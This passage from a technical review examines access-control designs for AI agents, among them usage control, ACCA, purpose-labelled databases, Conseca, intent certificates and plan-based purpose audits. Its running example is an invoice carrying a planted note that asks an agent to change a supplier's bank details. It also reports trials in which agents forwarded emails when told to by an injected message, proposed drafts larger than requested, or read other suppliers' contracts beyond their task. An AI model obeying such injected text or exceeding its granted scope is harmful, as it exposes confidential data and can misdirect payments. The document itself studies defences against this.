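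Agents constantly create objects such as drafts, files and sub-agents. Zhang and colleagues could allow this only under restrictions that keep the number of new objects finite. Ahmed and Sandhu (2017) report a later result in which safety remains decidable with unlimited creation, as long as the attributes have finitely many values. Rajkumar and Sandhu note in *Safety Decidability for Pre-Authorization Usage Control with Identifier Attribute Domains* that a single attribute with infinitely many values can make safety undecidable even if the system never creates an object. A budget therefore needs an upper limit, and a purpose chosen from a fixed list is easier to analyse than free text of any length.

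Dana's rules are still easy to review. Paying requires the purpose "pay 317", and no use by the agent changes `purpose`, so the agent can't make a payment unless Dana acts. But if someone added a convenient rule, in the style of task-based authorization, that changed the purpose to "pay 317" after a successful check, the agent could go from a request to check an invoice to making a payment on its own. Safety analysis can help find such paths in a system with hundreds of rules.

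However, all these results are about decisions made before use, the part of the model that most resembles ordinary access control. Zhang and colleagues left ongoing authorization to later work because its outcome depends on which uses overlap and on whether each one ends normally or the system revokes it. They also assume that uses happen one after another, and they leave out outside events, such as a customer topping up a balance.

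### Data that has left the monitor

Revoking access to a document doesn't take back what someone has already read. Akaichi and Kirrane present this as a main reason for usage control, because ordinary access control gives data owners no control over how their data is used once they have granted access.

The classic answer is to put a second monitor on the recipient's device to keep enforcing the rules on the local copy. Park and Sandhu include such a monitor in the scope of their model but don't describe how it would work, and it requires the device to have hardware or software that the data's owner can trust. An obligation can address part of the same problem. In an example from Akaichi and Kirrane, a rule requires a marketing company that downloads user data to delete it within ten days, but the company still has to carry out the deletion.

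When Dana's agent opens another supplier's contract, the text becomes part of the agent's trajectory. If the system then revokes access, the program around the model could delete the contract from the trajectory. It would be harder to find every sentence the agent has since written that draws on the contract, and a report that already quotes the other supplier's prices would still contain them.

### U-XACML and UCON+

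U-XACML and UCON+ later took usage control from theory towards working software. U-XACML adds usage control to XACML, a standard language for access policies. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, credits U-XACML and later implementations with bringing continuous decisions and changing attributes into policy engines and distributed systems. UCON+ then broadened monitoring, policy administration and delegation, two of which the core model had left out.

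This is progress on expressing and running the rules, but it doesn't solve the problem of attributes. An engine that re-evaluates a policy perfectly will still act on a false attribute value.

Such an engine also went a long time without a precise specification. Schöpp, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying a Usage Control System*, consider the XACML standard a good enough specification for ordinary attribute-based policies, but say that attributes that change make specification much more complex. They name continuous control, obligations and concurrency as the difficult areas. They specify UCON+ in Answer Set Programming, a kind of logic programming in which a solver works out which outcomes a set of rules permits. Engineers can test an engine against such a specification, which matters if two engines with the same policy could each stop a different one of two simultaneous payments.

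### Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization

Shajari's own proposal, ACCA, applies continuous decisions to AI agents. It determines how much an agent should be free to do at the moment, given the evidence that the agent can do the job under present conditions, whereas usage control determines whether a particular use may continue.

1. The principal sets a ceiling on the agent's authority, which the system can never exceed.
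2. The system collects evidence about the agent, such as test results, and keeps only the items that are both valid (genuine and in date) and applicable (obtained under conditions like the present ones).
3. That evidence supports claims, for example that the agent trades safely without supervision.
4. A policy turns the claims into the agent's effective authority, which covers the actions it may take, their maximum value and whether a human must approve them.
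5. When a relevant fact changes, the system repeats the steps that depend on it. If the effective authority comes out different, a counter called the authority epoch goes up by one.
6. Each approved action carries the epoch in which the system approved it, and the enforcement point rejects any action from an earlier epoch.

The distinction in step 2 is the most useful addition. Suppose Dana's company has tested the agent on invoices that arrive as structured records, but the March invoice is a scan. The test results are still genuine, but they provide little evidence of how the agent will handle this invoice. ACCA could let the agent propose the payment but no longer make it, even though the agent, its credentials and Dana's request have not changed.

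Step 6 deals with a decision that becomes outdated while an action waits. Shajari cites a case from the security organisation OWASP in which a purchasing agent is authorized, the user's spending limit then falls, and the purchase goes ahead on the old authorization. With epochs, the lower limit would start a new one and the old authorization would fail.

Only ACCA's author has tested it, in a prototype built on an open-source trading program with a simulated broker. In the main test, the market entered conditions for which the agent had not been evaluated. The agent's maximum order fell from $10,000 to $1,000 and it lost permission to trade live, but it regained both when the market returned to normal. With the same evidence, a more tolerant policy let the agent keep trading live with a maximum order of $5,000. Changing a dashboard's colour theme did not affect the agent's authority, as intended.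 When the agent presented an order from an earlier epoch, the system rejected it before it reached the broker.

These tests show that the prototype works as designed. The test program supplied each change directly, so the results don't show how quickly a real system would notice that a market had become abnormal. The tests also didn't compare the prototype with another well-built continuous system, which might do as well with simpler rules. Recalculating authority took under four microseconds on average, but Shajari measured that in a separate security-operations configuration and excluded network delays and the model's running time.

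Another gap is that the epoch doesn't change if Dana withdraws approval for one payment but leaves the agent's general authority in place. Shajari proposes a second version number for such cases, but the prototype doesn't include it.

### The agent chooses its own requests

Two features of usage control work well for agents: a permission that ends when the principal's instructions change, and a budget that shrinks as the agent uses it. Both depend on facts a computer can record exactly. The difficulty is that an agent decides for itself what to ask for next, whereas a subject in the classic examples wants something specific, such as an e-book, and the policy limits how much of it they can have.

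As a result, checking permission during use adds little. Reading a contract takes a fraction of a second, which leaves hardly any time to revoke access, so the continuous check becomes a separate check on each request. A designer could treat the whole session as one use, but then a failed permission check would end the session, and Dana would lose her invoice check because the agent had opened one wrong file.

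Obligations don't help much either. The system could require the agent to state a reason before opening each record and check that it did. But the agent writes the reason, and an agent that has followed a note in an invoice can still write a plausible one.

In ACCA, a monitor could report that an agent had lost focus on its task or was following instructions from an untrusted document, and the policy could then reduce the agent's authority. Shajari neither built nor tested such a monitor. Until something detects the drift, the agent keeps its authority, because the epoch changes only in response to facts that have reached the system. If the policy relies on such reports, attackers could also fake signs of trouble to make an agent lose authority it should have.

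Mutable attributes can catch some drift without any judgment about purpose. Both formal versions of usage control can express a Chinese Wall policy, which banks and consultancies use to manage conflicts of interest. Under this policy, someone who has seen one client's files may not see a competitor's. If the policy had applied to Dana's agent, opening one supplier's records would have blocked access to all the others, and the agent would never have reached the other contracts. The rule takes little computation and leaves little room for dispute. But it would also block a task that compares two suppliers' prices, and an agent that opened the wrong supplier's file first would lose access to the right one.

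## The view that a declared purpose should be matched against permitted purposes

Usage control lets Dana's company record that her agent's purpose is "check 317", but it doesn't determine which records that purpose covers. In purpose-based access control, someone labels each piece of data with the purposes it may or may not serve, called its intended purposes. Each request has an access purpose, which is what the requester wants the data for, and the system compares it with the data's intended purposes. This comparison is exact and takes little compute. Finding out what a request is for is much harder, and this was the approach's weak point long before anyone applied it to agents.

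### From privacy promises to a purpose tree

The idea comes from work on privacy. If a shop promises to use customers' addresses only for deliveries, a table of who may do what can't express that promise, because it limits what the data is used for. *Hippocratic Databases* (Agrawal, Kiernan and colleagues, 2002) proposed databases that would enforce such promises. Its ten principles include requirements that a database store the purposes of personal information alongside it, run only queries consistent with those purposes, and keep the information no longer than the purposes require.

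Their example is an online bookseller. For the purpose "purchase", it keeps a customer's address for a month and may give it to the delivery company. For "registration", it keeps the address for three years and gives it to nobody. A separate table lists which applications may use each item for each purpose, so the shipping application can read the address but not the credit card details.

Byun, Bertino and Li (2004), in *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems*, turned the idea into a formal model. They arrange purposes in a tree, with the most general at the top. A small tree for Dana's department could be:

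```
Accounts
├── Invoices
│   ├── Checking invoices
│   └── Paying invoices
└── Suppliers
    ├── Reviewing contracts
    └── Updating records
```

The label on a piece of data has two parts, a set of allowed intended purposes (AIP) and a set of prohibited ones (PIP). Each set covers more of the tree than the purposes it names:

AIP\* = all descendants of the purposes in AIP

PIP\* = all descendants and all ancestors of the purposes in PIP

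A purpose counts as its own ancestor and descendant. An access purpose AP complies with the label if and only if

AP ∉ PIP\* ∧ AP ∈ AIP\*

so a prohibition overrides a permission. Here are three possible labels and their results for three access purposes.

| Data | AIP | PIP | Checking invoices | Paying invoices | Invoices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices and orders | Invoices | None | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
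| Suppliers' bank accounts | Invoices, Updating records | Checking invoices | Denied | Allowed | Denied |
| Contracts | Suppliers | None | Denied | Denied | Denied |

For the bank accounts, AIP\* contains "Invoices", "Checking invoices", "Paying invoices" and "Updating records". PIP\* contains "Checking invoices" and its ancestors, "Invoices" and "Accounts". "Paying invoices" is in AIP\* but not in PIP\*, so it passes. "Invoices" fails even though the label lists it as allowed, because someone who requests data for invoice work in general might use it for checking.

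If the agent's access purpose is "Checking invoices", these labels stop it from opening other suppliers' contracts or accessing the bank details. When Dana later asks for the payment, the access purpose changes to "Paying invoices" and nobody has to relabel anything. But the company would need its own rule for creating the payment. Byun and colleagues propose an extension to SQL (the standard database language) in which reads, updates and deletions carry an access purpose, but an insertion only sets the new row's labels.

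The tree also doesn't represent individual tasks. Every invoice in the company fits "Checking invoices", so the agent could read all of them while checking one. This supplier's contract is probably relevant to Dana's question about the price, but if the company relabels contracts so that the agent can read it, the agent can read every other supplier's contract too. A purpose called "Checking invoice 317" would avoid this, but then someone has to choose the records for each new task, which amounts to writing an exact grant.

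### Labels and rewritten queries

A label can apply to a whole table, a column, a row or a single cell. Cell labels suit customer data, because one customer may agree to marketing by phone and another may not. A company that treats all its suppliers alike can label the bank account column once.

*Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection* (Byun, Bertino and Li, 2005) adds inheritance, so that a label on a document also covers its parts. A more specific label can override a weak inherited label but not a strong one. Dana's company could weakly prohibit using contracts to check invoices, then allow it for one contract that sets out prices line by line.

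To enforce the labels, the system rewrites each query before running it. The requester adds a purpose at the end:

```
SELECT number, total FROM invoices FOR checking_invoices
```

If the label covers a table or column, the system tests it once and rejects the whole query if the test fails. For row and cell labels, the system adds a condition to the query that tests each label as the database reads the data. The system stores purposes as strings of bits, so each test takes two elementary operations. If a requester leaves out the purpose, the system uses the root of the tree, here "Accounts", which gives the least access because it matches only data open to every purpose.

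The test has to happen inside the query. *Limiting Disclosure in Hippocratic Databases* (LeFevre, Agrawal and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of Bob, who has hepatitis and lets the hospital disclose his name but not his illness. If an application fetches all patients with hepatitis and then blanks out the illness, Bob's name is still on the list, and anyone who knows the query can infer that he has hepatitis.

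How a database handles prohibited values matters more for an agent than for a billing program. In the 2004 model of Byun and colleagues, the database leaves a row out of the results if the query needs any prohibited value in it. In LeFevre and colleagues' approach, the database returns a blank in place of the value. The requester can't tell a prohibited value from a missing one in either case, so an agent that gets no delivery note might report that the supplier never sent the goods.

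### Where the access purpose comes from

The simplest way to learn a request's purpose is to have the requester declare it. Byun and colleagues use this method in their 2004 model and admit that it "requires complete trust on the users". With an agent, a declaration has the same weakness as a stated reason under usage control, because the model writes it. If Dana's agent follows the note in the invoice, it can send the change of bank details with the purpose "Updating records", and the label on the bank accounts will allow it. The declaration would be accurate, because the agent has taken on a new task that "Updating records" correctly describes.

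The 2005 model adds a check on the person's role. Requesters still state a purpose, but the system verifies that their role entitles them to use it. Byun and colleagues noticed that existing roles often don't match purposes. In their example, a company wants only certain people in its e-marketing team to use data for "Service-Update". The team has one role for analysts and another for writers, and neither consists of the right people. Their solution is a conditional role, a pair ⟨*r*, *C*⟩ of a role and a condition:

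⟨E-Marketing, ServiceType = "Update-Info" ∧ timeofday ≥ 9 ∧ timeofday ≤ 17⟩

Team members can use the purpose only if their own record contains the right service type, and only during office hours. *A conditional purpose-based access control model with dynamic roles* (Kabir, Wang and Bertino, 2011) also verifies the access purpose from facts about the requester and the context, and lets a label allow a purpose only under certain conditions.

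These checks establish that someone may declare a purpose, but not that they are using the data for it. An employee with two permitted purposes can read a record under one and use it for the other. Dana's agent checks invoices, pays them and updates supplier records on different days, so its role must include all three purposes. Restricting purposes by time of day doesn't help when the invoice check, the note and the payment all happen within an hour.

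A third possibility is for the system to infer the purpose. In the design by LeFevre and colleagues, the database looks up the purpose in a table based on which application sent the query, and the user doesn't choose it. This works well for an application that does one job, but Byun and colleagues point out that it fails when an application registered under one purpose uses data for several. The problem is especially severe for general-purpose agents, which can use data for many purposes.

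The company could recover some of the benefit by running separate agents for checking and paying, each with its own credential and a fixed purpose. The checking agent couldn't declare "Paying invoices", as long as it also couldn't start the payment agent. The company might also infer an agent's purpose from its behaviour, although a single action usually fits several purposes.

### Purposes too broad to exclude anything

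The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" for collecting personal data. The purpose "accounts" is explicit and legitimate, but it isn't specific enough, because it would let Dana's agent do nearly anything in the department.

In the model of Byun, Bertino and Li, a broad purpose is equally dangerous on data and in a role, but does little harm in a request. Data labeled "Accounts" admits every purpose in the tree, and a role with permission to use a purpose may also use all its descendants. A request that declares the purpose "Accounts", however, fails on any record with a narrower label or a prohibition.

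This last protection depends on the rule that a prohibition also blocks ancestors, which some later systems drop. *Messaging with Purpose Limitation* (Wolf, Pallas and Tai, 2021) applies purposes to streams of messages, such as the locations of shared cars, and its prohibitions block only a purpose and its descendants. If a label allows marketing but prohibits individualized marketing, a subscriber who declares "individualized marketing" gets nothing. One who declares "marketing" gets the data and can use it for individualized marketing too, so subscribers have a reason to declare less specific purposes.

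Narrower purposes can record consent more precisely. Agrawal and colleagues describe Bob, who accepts telemarketing calls at home but not at work. If the database records his consent for telemarketing as a whole, a telemarketing query can retrieve his work number. They suggest splitting the purpose into "telemarketing-home" and "telemarketing-business". But each split adds labels to maintain and fine distinctions to make when choosing an access purpose, and a person in a hurry will tend to pick the broad one.

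### After the data has been read

Like usage control, labels do little to restrict how data is used once someone has read it. A "sticky policy" would keep the purposes attached to data in force wherever the data goes, but Byun and colleagues leave this to future work.

Agents make this gap wider because one session can mix purposes. Dana's agent reads the purchase order under "Checking invoices" and the bank account under "Paying invoices", and both end up in the same trajectory. If she then asks it to write to another supplier about prices, it can draw on everything it has read without sending the database a new request, so there is no access purpose to check.

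Permission can also change while data is still arriving. Wolf and colleagues compared checking a subscription once, when it starts, with checking every message. Without their software, the system handled 6,254 messages a second. The single check reduced throughput by 12.6%, and checking every message reduced it by 25.9%, or 20.1% when the system reused earlier decisions. Scanning messages for purpose commands alone reduced throughput by 13.6%, so the single check added practically no overhead. With the single check, the system re-evaluates existing subscriptions when someone changes the permitted purposes, and pauses those that no longer comply. This gives much of the benefit of continuous checking with less overhead, as long as the system is notified of every change. It doesn't detect a subscriber who starts using the same stream for another purpose.

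### Conseca: a policy written for each request

A purpose tree suits an organisation whose work falls into known categories, but people ask agents for things nobody has categorised. Two recent designs drop the tree and derive limits from the request.

Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) propose Conseca in *Contextual Agent Security*. When the user submits a task, a language model writes a policy for it, and ordinary code then checks each of the agent's actions against that policy. The model that writes the policy receives the request, descriptions of the tools and some context that the developer has chosen to trust, such as file names and email addresses. Like the model that translates tasks in PAuth, it never receives the contents of emails or files.

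In one example, Alice asks the agent to find unread work emails and respond to any that are urgent. The policy forbids deleting emails but allows sending them if the sender is Alice, the recipient has a work.com address and the subject contains "urgent". Each rule comes with a reason in plain English so a person can review it.

The example also shows how a rule can differ from its stated reason. The reason limits recipients to users on the work email list, but the rule accepts any address at work.com. Nothing restricts the body of the email. Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts to check that the reasons match the rules, and suggest automating this check in future.

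They tested a prototype on 20 office tasks, such as backing up important files. With no policy, the agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks. It completed 12.0 with Conseca, 12.2 with a fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion, and none with a fixed policy that blocked all changes. They also planted an email telling the agent to forward messages about urgent security problems to another employee. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort emails. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had told the agent to do what urgent emails asked for.

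A test with one planted email is weak evidence of security, but the exception shows that when the user's purpose is to do whatever certain messages ask, a policy based on that purpose has to allow those actions. Like PAuth, Conseca has difficulty with tasks that depend on data not yet read, such as carrying out the requests in a manager's email.

Conseca also judges each action separately. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that an agent under an attacker's influence could propose a series of harmless-looking actions that together reach a harmful goal. It also objects that the design assumes the policy generator is safe. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge the first problem and give the milder example of an agent flooding an inbox with emails that are each harmless.

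### Intent certificates

*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the derived purpose a more formal role. It adds a layer to OpenPort, a gateway between agents and applications. OpenPort already checks permissions and can hold risky changes for review.

1. The gateway takes the user's authenticated message and trusted details of the request, such as who sent it. It excludes attachments, web pages, tool results, the agent's own replies and long-term memory.
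2. A classifier turns the message into a short-lived **intent certificate**. This lists the allowed and denied classes of action (such as read, summarize, create, update and delete), the records involved and the largest permitted effect. It also contains a confidence score and an expiry time.
3. The gateway removes every tool that the certificate doesn't justify from the list the agent sees.
4. When the agent proposes a call, the gateway estimates its effect and compares the tool, the contents of the call and the effect with the certificate.
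5. The gateway then denies the call, asks for clarification, saves a draft, runs a trial calculation of the impact, asks for confirmation or executes the call.

The certificate can only narrow the permissions that the agent already has. Zhu and Wang write this as

*P*session(*u*) ⪯ *P*static(*a*)

where *u* is the user's request, *a* is the application the agent runs as, and ⪯ means "no more permissive than". The check in step 4 is

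Consistent(*C*, *t*, *x*, *ê*) = Class(*t*) ⊆ *I*⁺ ∧ Class(*t*) ∩ *I*⁻ = ∅ ∧ *B*ᴿ(*x*) = 1 ∧ *B*ᴱ(*ê*) = 1

Here *C* is the certificate, *t* the tool, *x* the contents of the call and *ê* the estimated effect. *I*⁺ and *I*⁻ are the allowed and denied classes, and *B*ᴿ and *B*ᴱ test whether the records and the effect are within bounds.

Because of the narrowing rule, a mistaken or manipulated classifier can never give the agent access that the company had withheld. But Dana's agent already has permission to pay invoices and change supplier records, so this guarantee doesn't limit it to her request. That requires a further guarantee, which Zhu and Wang say holds only if the certificate represents the request correctly and the gateway doesn't underestimate what a call will do.

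Deriving the purpose on the server prevents false declarations, because the agent no longer declares anything. Broad vocabulary is still partly a problem, because "read" and "update" are kinds of action, and "read" covers both checking an invoice and studying a rival supplier's prices. The system therefore has to rely mainly on the bounds on records and amounts to restrict the agent.

### The trials of intent certificates

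Enforcement worked when Zhu and Wang wrote the certificates themselves. In a scripted test with 74 attacks or ambiguous requests, the agent saw no unjustified high-risk tools and the gateway accepted no inconsistent actions.

Models were much worse at writing certificates. Three open-weight models, each classifying 55 requests, identified the class of action correctly in 73% to 85% of cases but the records involved in only 18% to 58%. GPT-OSS-120B, the best of the three at identifying records, marked 86% of high-risk requests as suitable for immediate execution, a judgment the gateway is designed to override.

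In a separate test on 54 attack tasks, hiding tools reduced the share of unsafe proposals for all three models, but not by enough. For Qwen3-Next-80B, the share fell from 93% to 70%. When the system also checked the contents of each call, it accepted no unsafe proposals.

The main experiment tested all the parts together. Each model wrote certificates and proposed actions for 34 tasks, three times each. Across all models, this gave 198 trials with attacks or ambiguous requests and 108 with ordinary ones. The gateway accepted 40 actions that went beyond the request, which Zhu and Wang call "unsafe accepted authority". The rate ranged from 0.0909 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.2727 for Qwen3-Next-80B. All 40 actions were drafts, and none was executed.

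They rightly count the drafts as failures anyway, because a draft stays in the system, takes up a reviewer's time and may mislead the reviewer into approving it. In 24 cases the agent tried to create something with a larger amount than the user had asked for, and the certificate's limits were missing or too weak to stop it. In the other 16, a deletion was disguised as the creation of a record.

It is hard to credit the certificates with the absence of unsafe executions, because OpenPort already turns many changes into drafts and executed nothing unsafe in the scripted test even without certificates. Zhu and Wang didn't run the models on OpenPort without certificates. The ordinary tasks are another reason for caution, since the system completed none of the 108 without review and produced a usable draft for 36. Of the rest, 67 failed because the agent sent a malformed call, so the low score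 reflects the models' errors at least as much as strict authorization.

Zhu and Wang then asked whether more standardised certificates would have caught the 40 unsafe drafts. They applied rules to the recorded trials that standardised field names and required explicit limits. Stricter limits reduced the unsafe rate from 20.2% to 7.6%, and a stricter final check reduced it to zero. Usable drafts for ordinary tasks fell from 36 to 15, or from 33% to 14%. They wrote the rules after seeing the failures and did not rerun the models under them, so results on new tasks would probably be less clear-cut.

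### The note in the invoice

Suppose Dana's message is "check invoice 317 against purchase order 88". A good certificate for it would be:

```
Allowed classes:  read, summarize
Denied classes:   create, update, delete, export, admin
Records:          invoice 317, purchase order 88
Effects:          no changes
```

The note about new bank details arrives inside the invoice, which is a tool result, so the classifier never reads it. Even if the agent treats the note as true, the gateway prevents it from acting on it. The gateway hides the tool for updating suppliers, and if the agent has seen the tool's name somewhere and calls it anyway, the gateway denies the call because "update" is not an allowed class.

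This certificate's limit on classes is more dependable than its limit on records, since models usually recognised the class of action. In a smaller trial with tasks modelled on other benchmarks, all six prompt-injection attempts ended in a clarification or a block. The limit on records would keep the agent out of other suppliers' contracts, but models often got that limit wrong, and even a correct one would exclude the delivery note.

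A subtler note could say that payment for this invoice should go to a new account, without asking for a change to the supplier's record. When Dana later asks the agent to pay the invoice, the gateway issues a new certificate that allows a payment. Her message mentions neither the account nor the amount, and the certificate can't take them from the invoice. Under the design, the gateway should deny a call it can't check against a limit, or ask her about it. In the main trial, however, 15 of the unsafe drafts got through with certificates that contained no enforceable limits.

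Zhu and Wang acknowledge that certificates alone don't stop attacks that change the details of an action the user has authorized, and say that the system also has to track where those details came from. PAuth uses signed envelopes to track this.

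## The view that purpose lies in the plan and not in the single action

Checks based on labels and intent certificates mostly cover one request at a time. The objection is that the same request can serve different purposes, and the request alone may not show which. Dana's agent might open a supplier's contract to explain a price on an invoice or to gather material for a negotiation, and the accounting system receives the same call either way. To tell the two apart, a check has to cover the steps around the call.

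### Purpose as part of a workflow

In *Enforcing Purpose of Use via Workflows*, Jafari, Safavi-Naini and Sheppard (2009) describe a physician who reads a patient's file once for treatment and once for research. The user and the role are the same both times, so a purpose attached to the role can't distinguish the two readings. They propose determining the purpose from the workflow, a set of tasks that people carry out in a particular order to reach a goal. The same medical test is then for treatment when it is part of a treatment workflow and for research when it is part of a research workflow.

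A policy officer designs each workflow and gives it a purpose. The workflow's description lists the tasks, their order, the roles that may perform them, and the kinds of data and actions each task involves. To start a workflow, a user fills in the actual people and records. The system then lists every access that could follow and checks each against the policy. If any access would violate the policy, the workflow doesn't start.

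That access might be on a branch the workflow would never have taken. Jafari and colleagues defend this strictness by arguing that a workflow stopped halfway no longer serves its purpose. They also describe an alternative, deciding whether to allow each task as it begins, which lets more workflows start but can stop some of them partway through.

Workflows also help with purposes that are too broad, such as "Checking invoices". Jafari and colleagues describe a customer who gives a bookshop her address for deliveries but means only the delivery of her own book. Her purpose can be limited to one run of the delivery workflow, started for her order. Similarly, one run of an invoice workflow could cover invoice 317 and its records. Jafari and colleagues left limiting a purpose to a single run to future work. *Modelling and Enforcing Purpose in Privacy Policies* (Jafari, 2013) later defined a language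 for purpose constraints on workflows.

This view is hard to apply to agents because it assumes that every access takes place in a workflow somebody has designed. A company could design a workflow for matching an invoice to an order, but once the agent starts looking for the cause of a price difference, it makes up the steps as it goes.

### Purpose as the goal of a plan

Someone also has to decide which sequences of steps serve which purpose. In *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*, Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2012) criticize earlier methods for leaving this to intuition. They define an action as being for a purpose if it is part of a plan for achieving that purpose.

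They model planning as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of making decisions step by step when the results are uncertain. It has five parts, ⟨*S*, *A*, *t*, *r*, *γ*⟩:

- *S* is the set of states the world can be in.
- *A* is the set of available actions.
- *t*(*s*, *a*) gives the probability of each next state after action *a* in state *s*.
- *r*(*s*, *a*) is the reward, a number for how good it is to take action *a* in state *s*.
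- *γ* is a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards worth less.

A strategy *σ* picks one action for each state. Its value from state *s* is the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the states that may come next:

*V*(*σ*, *s*) = *r*(*s*, *σ*(*s*)) + *γ* Σ *t*(*s*, *σ*(*s*))(*s*′) · *V*(*σ*, *s*′)

where the sum runs over all next states *s*′. An optimal strategy has the highest possible value in every state.

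The purpose is the reward function, *r*. When the purpose is treatment, *r* measures how much each action contributes to treating the patient, and a physician who acts only for treatment will follow an optimal strategy for that *r*.

Optimality alone doesn't rule out every pointless action, because once all the reward has been earned, further actions neither raise nor lower the total. Tschantz and colleagues therefore require actions to be non-redundant. Roughly, an action is redundant if the same sequence without it would serve the purpose just as well. Formally, they add an action called Stop, which earns no reward and can't be undone. They then discard any optimal strategy that continues where another optimal strategy would have taken the same actions and stopped.

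Non-redundancy is a weaker condition than necessity. A physician who needs either a specialist's opinion or an MRI scan to make a diagnosis doesn't need the scan in particular, but if the physician chooses it, the scan is still for diagnosis.

The main example is a physician who sends patients' X-rays to his own private practice for analysis. In the model, 90% of X-rays are clear enough for an immediate diagnosis. The rest need the analysis, which leads to a diagnosis 80% of the time. Sending an unclear X-ray is for treatment even when the analysis fails, but sending a clear one isn't, because it only delays the diagnosis.

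### The audit algorithm and its possible conclusions

The definition leads to an algorithm for checking a log of states and actions after the fact.

1. Check that the logged sequence is possible in the model. If not, return "true".
2. Compute *V*\*(*s*), the best achievable value from each state.
3. For each logged action, compute *Q*\*(*s*, *a*), the value of taking that action and then behaving optimally.
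4. If *Q*\*(*s*, *a*) is less than *V*\*(*s*), the action was not optimal. Return "true".
5. If *Q*\*(*s*, *a*) is zero or less and the action is not Stop, the action was redundant. Return "true".
6. If every action passes, return "false".

"True" means that nobody planning for this purpose alone would have behaved this way. If the rule is "only for treatment", the auditor runs the algorithm with the reward for treatment, and "true" proves a violation. If the rule is "not for profit", however, the auditor uses the reward for profit, and "true" proves that the physician obeyed.

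A result of "false" proves nothing in either case. If the physician profits from each referral, the best strategy for treatment can also be the best for profit, so a log that shows him sending an unclear X-ray fits both motives. Tschantz and colleagues call this "tenable deniability" and consider it practically impossible to prove that someone obeyed an "only for" rule. They aren't very worried, because such a physician still acts correctly, even if his motive is wrong.

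A proof of violation is also only as reliable as the model. The model in the example assumes that second opinions don't improve a diagnosis. If they do, a physician who honestly wanted one for a clear X-ray would fail the audit.

### The redundancy test on the other suppliers' contracts

The first event in Dana's session was drift. The agent found a price difference and opened other suppliers' contracts to explain it. If the purpose is to report whether the invoice matches the order, the test clearly shows that opening the contracts did not serve it, because the agent could already report the mismatch. Without that step, the report would have been just as good and would have arrived sooner.

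But Dana might also value an explanation. Suppose a report without one is worth 10, a report with one is worth 12, and the other contracts have a 30% chance of explaining the difference, perhaps by showing that everyone's prices have gone up. (All these figures are invented.) Reading those contracts first is worth *γ*(0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 10), or 10.6*γ*, compared with 10 for reporting at once. Whether the agent should read them first depends on how much Dana minds waiting and on what else it could read instead, such as this supplier's own contract, which might have an 80% chance of explaining the price.

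| Assumptions | Value of opening the other contracts now | Best alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation counts, *γ* = 0.9 | 9.54 | Report at once: 10 | Not for the purpose |
| Explanation counts, *γ* = 0.99 | 10.49 | Report at once: 10 | Could be for the purpose |
| The same, but this supplier's contract is available and unread | 11.52 | Read that contract first: 11.58 | Not for the purpose |

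Dana's one-sentence request doesn't determine any of these numbers. The test narrows the disagreement to whether "check the invoice" includes finding out why the invoice is wrong, but it can't settle that question.

The test also does not account for confidentiality. The reward measures only how well an action serves the purpose, so reading other suppliers' secrets does not lower it. An agent could read every contract in the company and still pass if each one improved the explanation a little. The company could subtract a penalty for each confidential record, but choosing the penalty means deciding how far the agent may go, which the test was meant to determine.

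### How people use the word "purpose"

Tschantz and colleagues also asked whether their definition matches ordinary usage. In their questionnaire, a hospital case worker shares a patient's record with an outside specialist, under a rule that allows this only for treatment. They varied the goal of the worker's plan and whether the specialist succeeded. Of the 207 people who completed it online, they excluded 20 who got two or more factual questions about the scenarios wrong, which left 187.

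| Goal of the plan | Treatment | Rule obeyed | Rule broken | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the patient | Succeeded | 97% | 2% | 1% |
| Treat the patient | Failed | 95% | 4% | 1% |
| Reduce costs | Succeeded | 24% | 71% | 5% |
| Reduce costs | Failed | 17% | 79% | 5% |

The plan mattered far more than the result. Nearly everyone excused a failed treatment, which counts against earlier methods that appear to accept an action only if it furthers the purpose. But a minority gave some weight to success, and the difference between 24% and 17% is statistically significant.

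Tschantz and colleagues acknowledge that mentioning a plan in every scenario may have led participants to think in terms of plans. The study is good evidence about the meaning of the word "purpose", but participants were given the worker's goal, and an auditor with only a log doesn't have that information.

### The criticism of role-based labels

Tschantz and colleagues point out that the role-based purpose labels in the model of Byun and colleagues come with no explanation of how to choose the purposes for a role, a gap that the planning definition makes clear.

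They also work out which policies such labels can enforce exactly. The labels pick out a fixed set of permitted actions, which the user may perform in any state, in any order and any number of times. So labels can permit or forbid sending X-rays, but can't permit it only when the X-ray is unclear. Similarly, labels can't let Dana's agent open a contract only after it has found that the invoice and the order don't match.

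Tschantz and colleagues accept that coarse labels can be useful. A hospital may let physicians open any record, because a refusal in an emergency could be dangerous, and check for abuse afterwards. Checking afterwards works less well when the access itself does the damage.

### More than one purpose

So far the model has assumed that someone acts for one purpose at a time. Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011) try to relax this assumption in *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, an earlier report on the same work, but only partly succeed.

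Some cases are easy to judge, such as a physician taking a coffee break between the X-ray and the diagnosis. The auditor can ignore the break because no rule covers it and it doesn't harm the diagnosis. Cases where one purpose leads to another are also manageable. Suppose a web company renames its games site for marketing reasons and then tells its users, including children, about the new address. The marketing decision made the message necessary, but the company sends it for customer service, so sending it doesn't necessarily break a promise not to contact children for marketing.

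An action's purpose is harder to identify when someone pursues several purposes at once. In the paper's example, a man in Philadelphia has a business meeting in New York and an invitation to lecture at a conference in Washington, which has promised to pay his travel expenses. He would drive to either one alone, but he has time for both only if he flies. An auditor might ask whether he would still have flown without the lecture. He wouldn't, so the lecture is a purpose of both flights, and by the same reasoning so is the meeting. The conference would then seem to owe him a flight to New York, which is absurd.

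The usual technique is to combine the rewards for several purposes into a weighted average, but this makes it difficult to tell which purpose a given action serves. Tschantz and colleagues conclude that people probably don't plan by optimizing such an average, and they leave the problem open.

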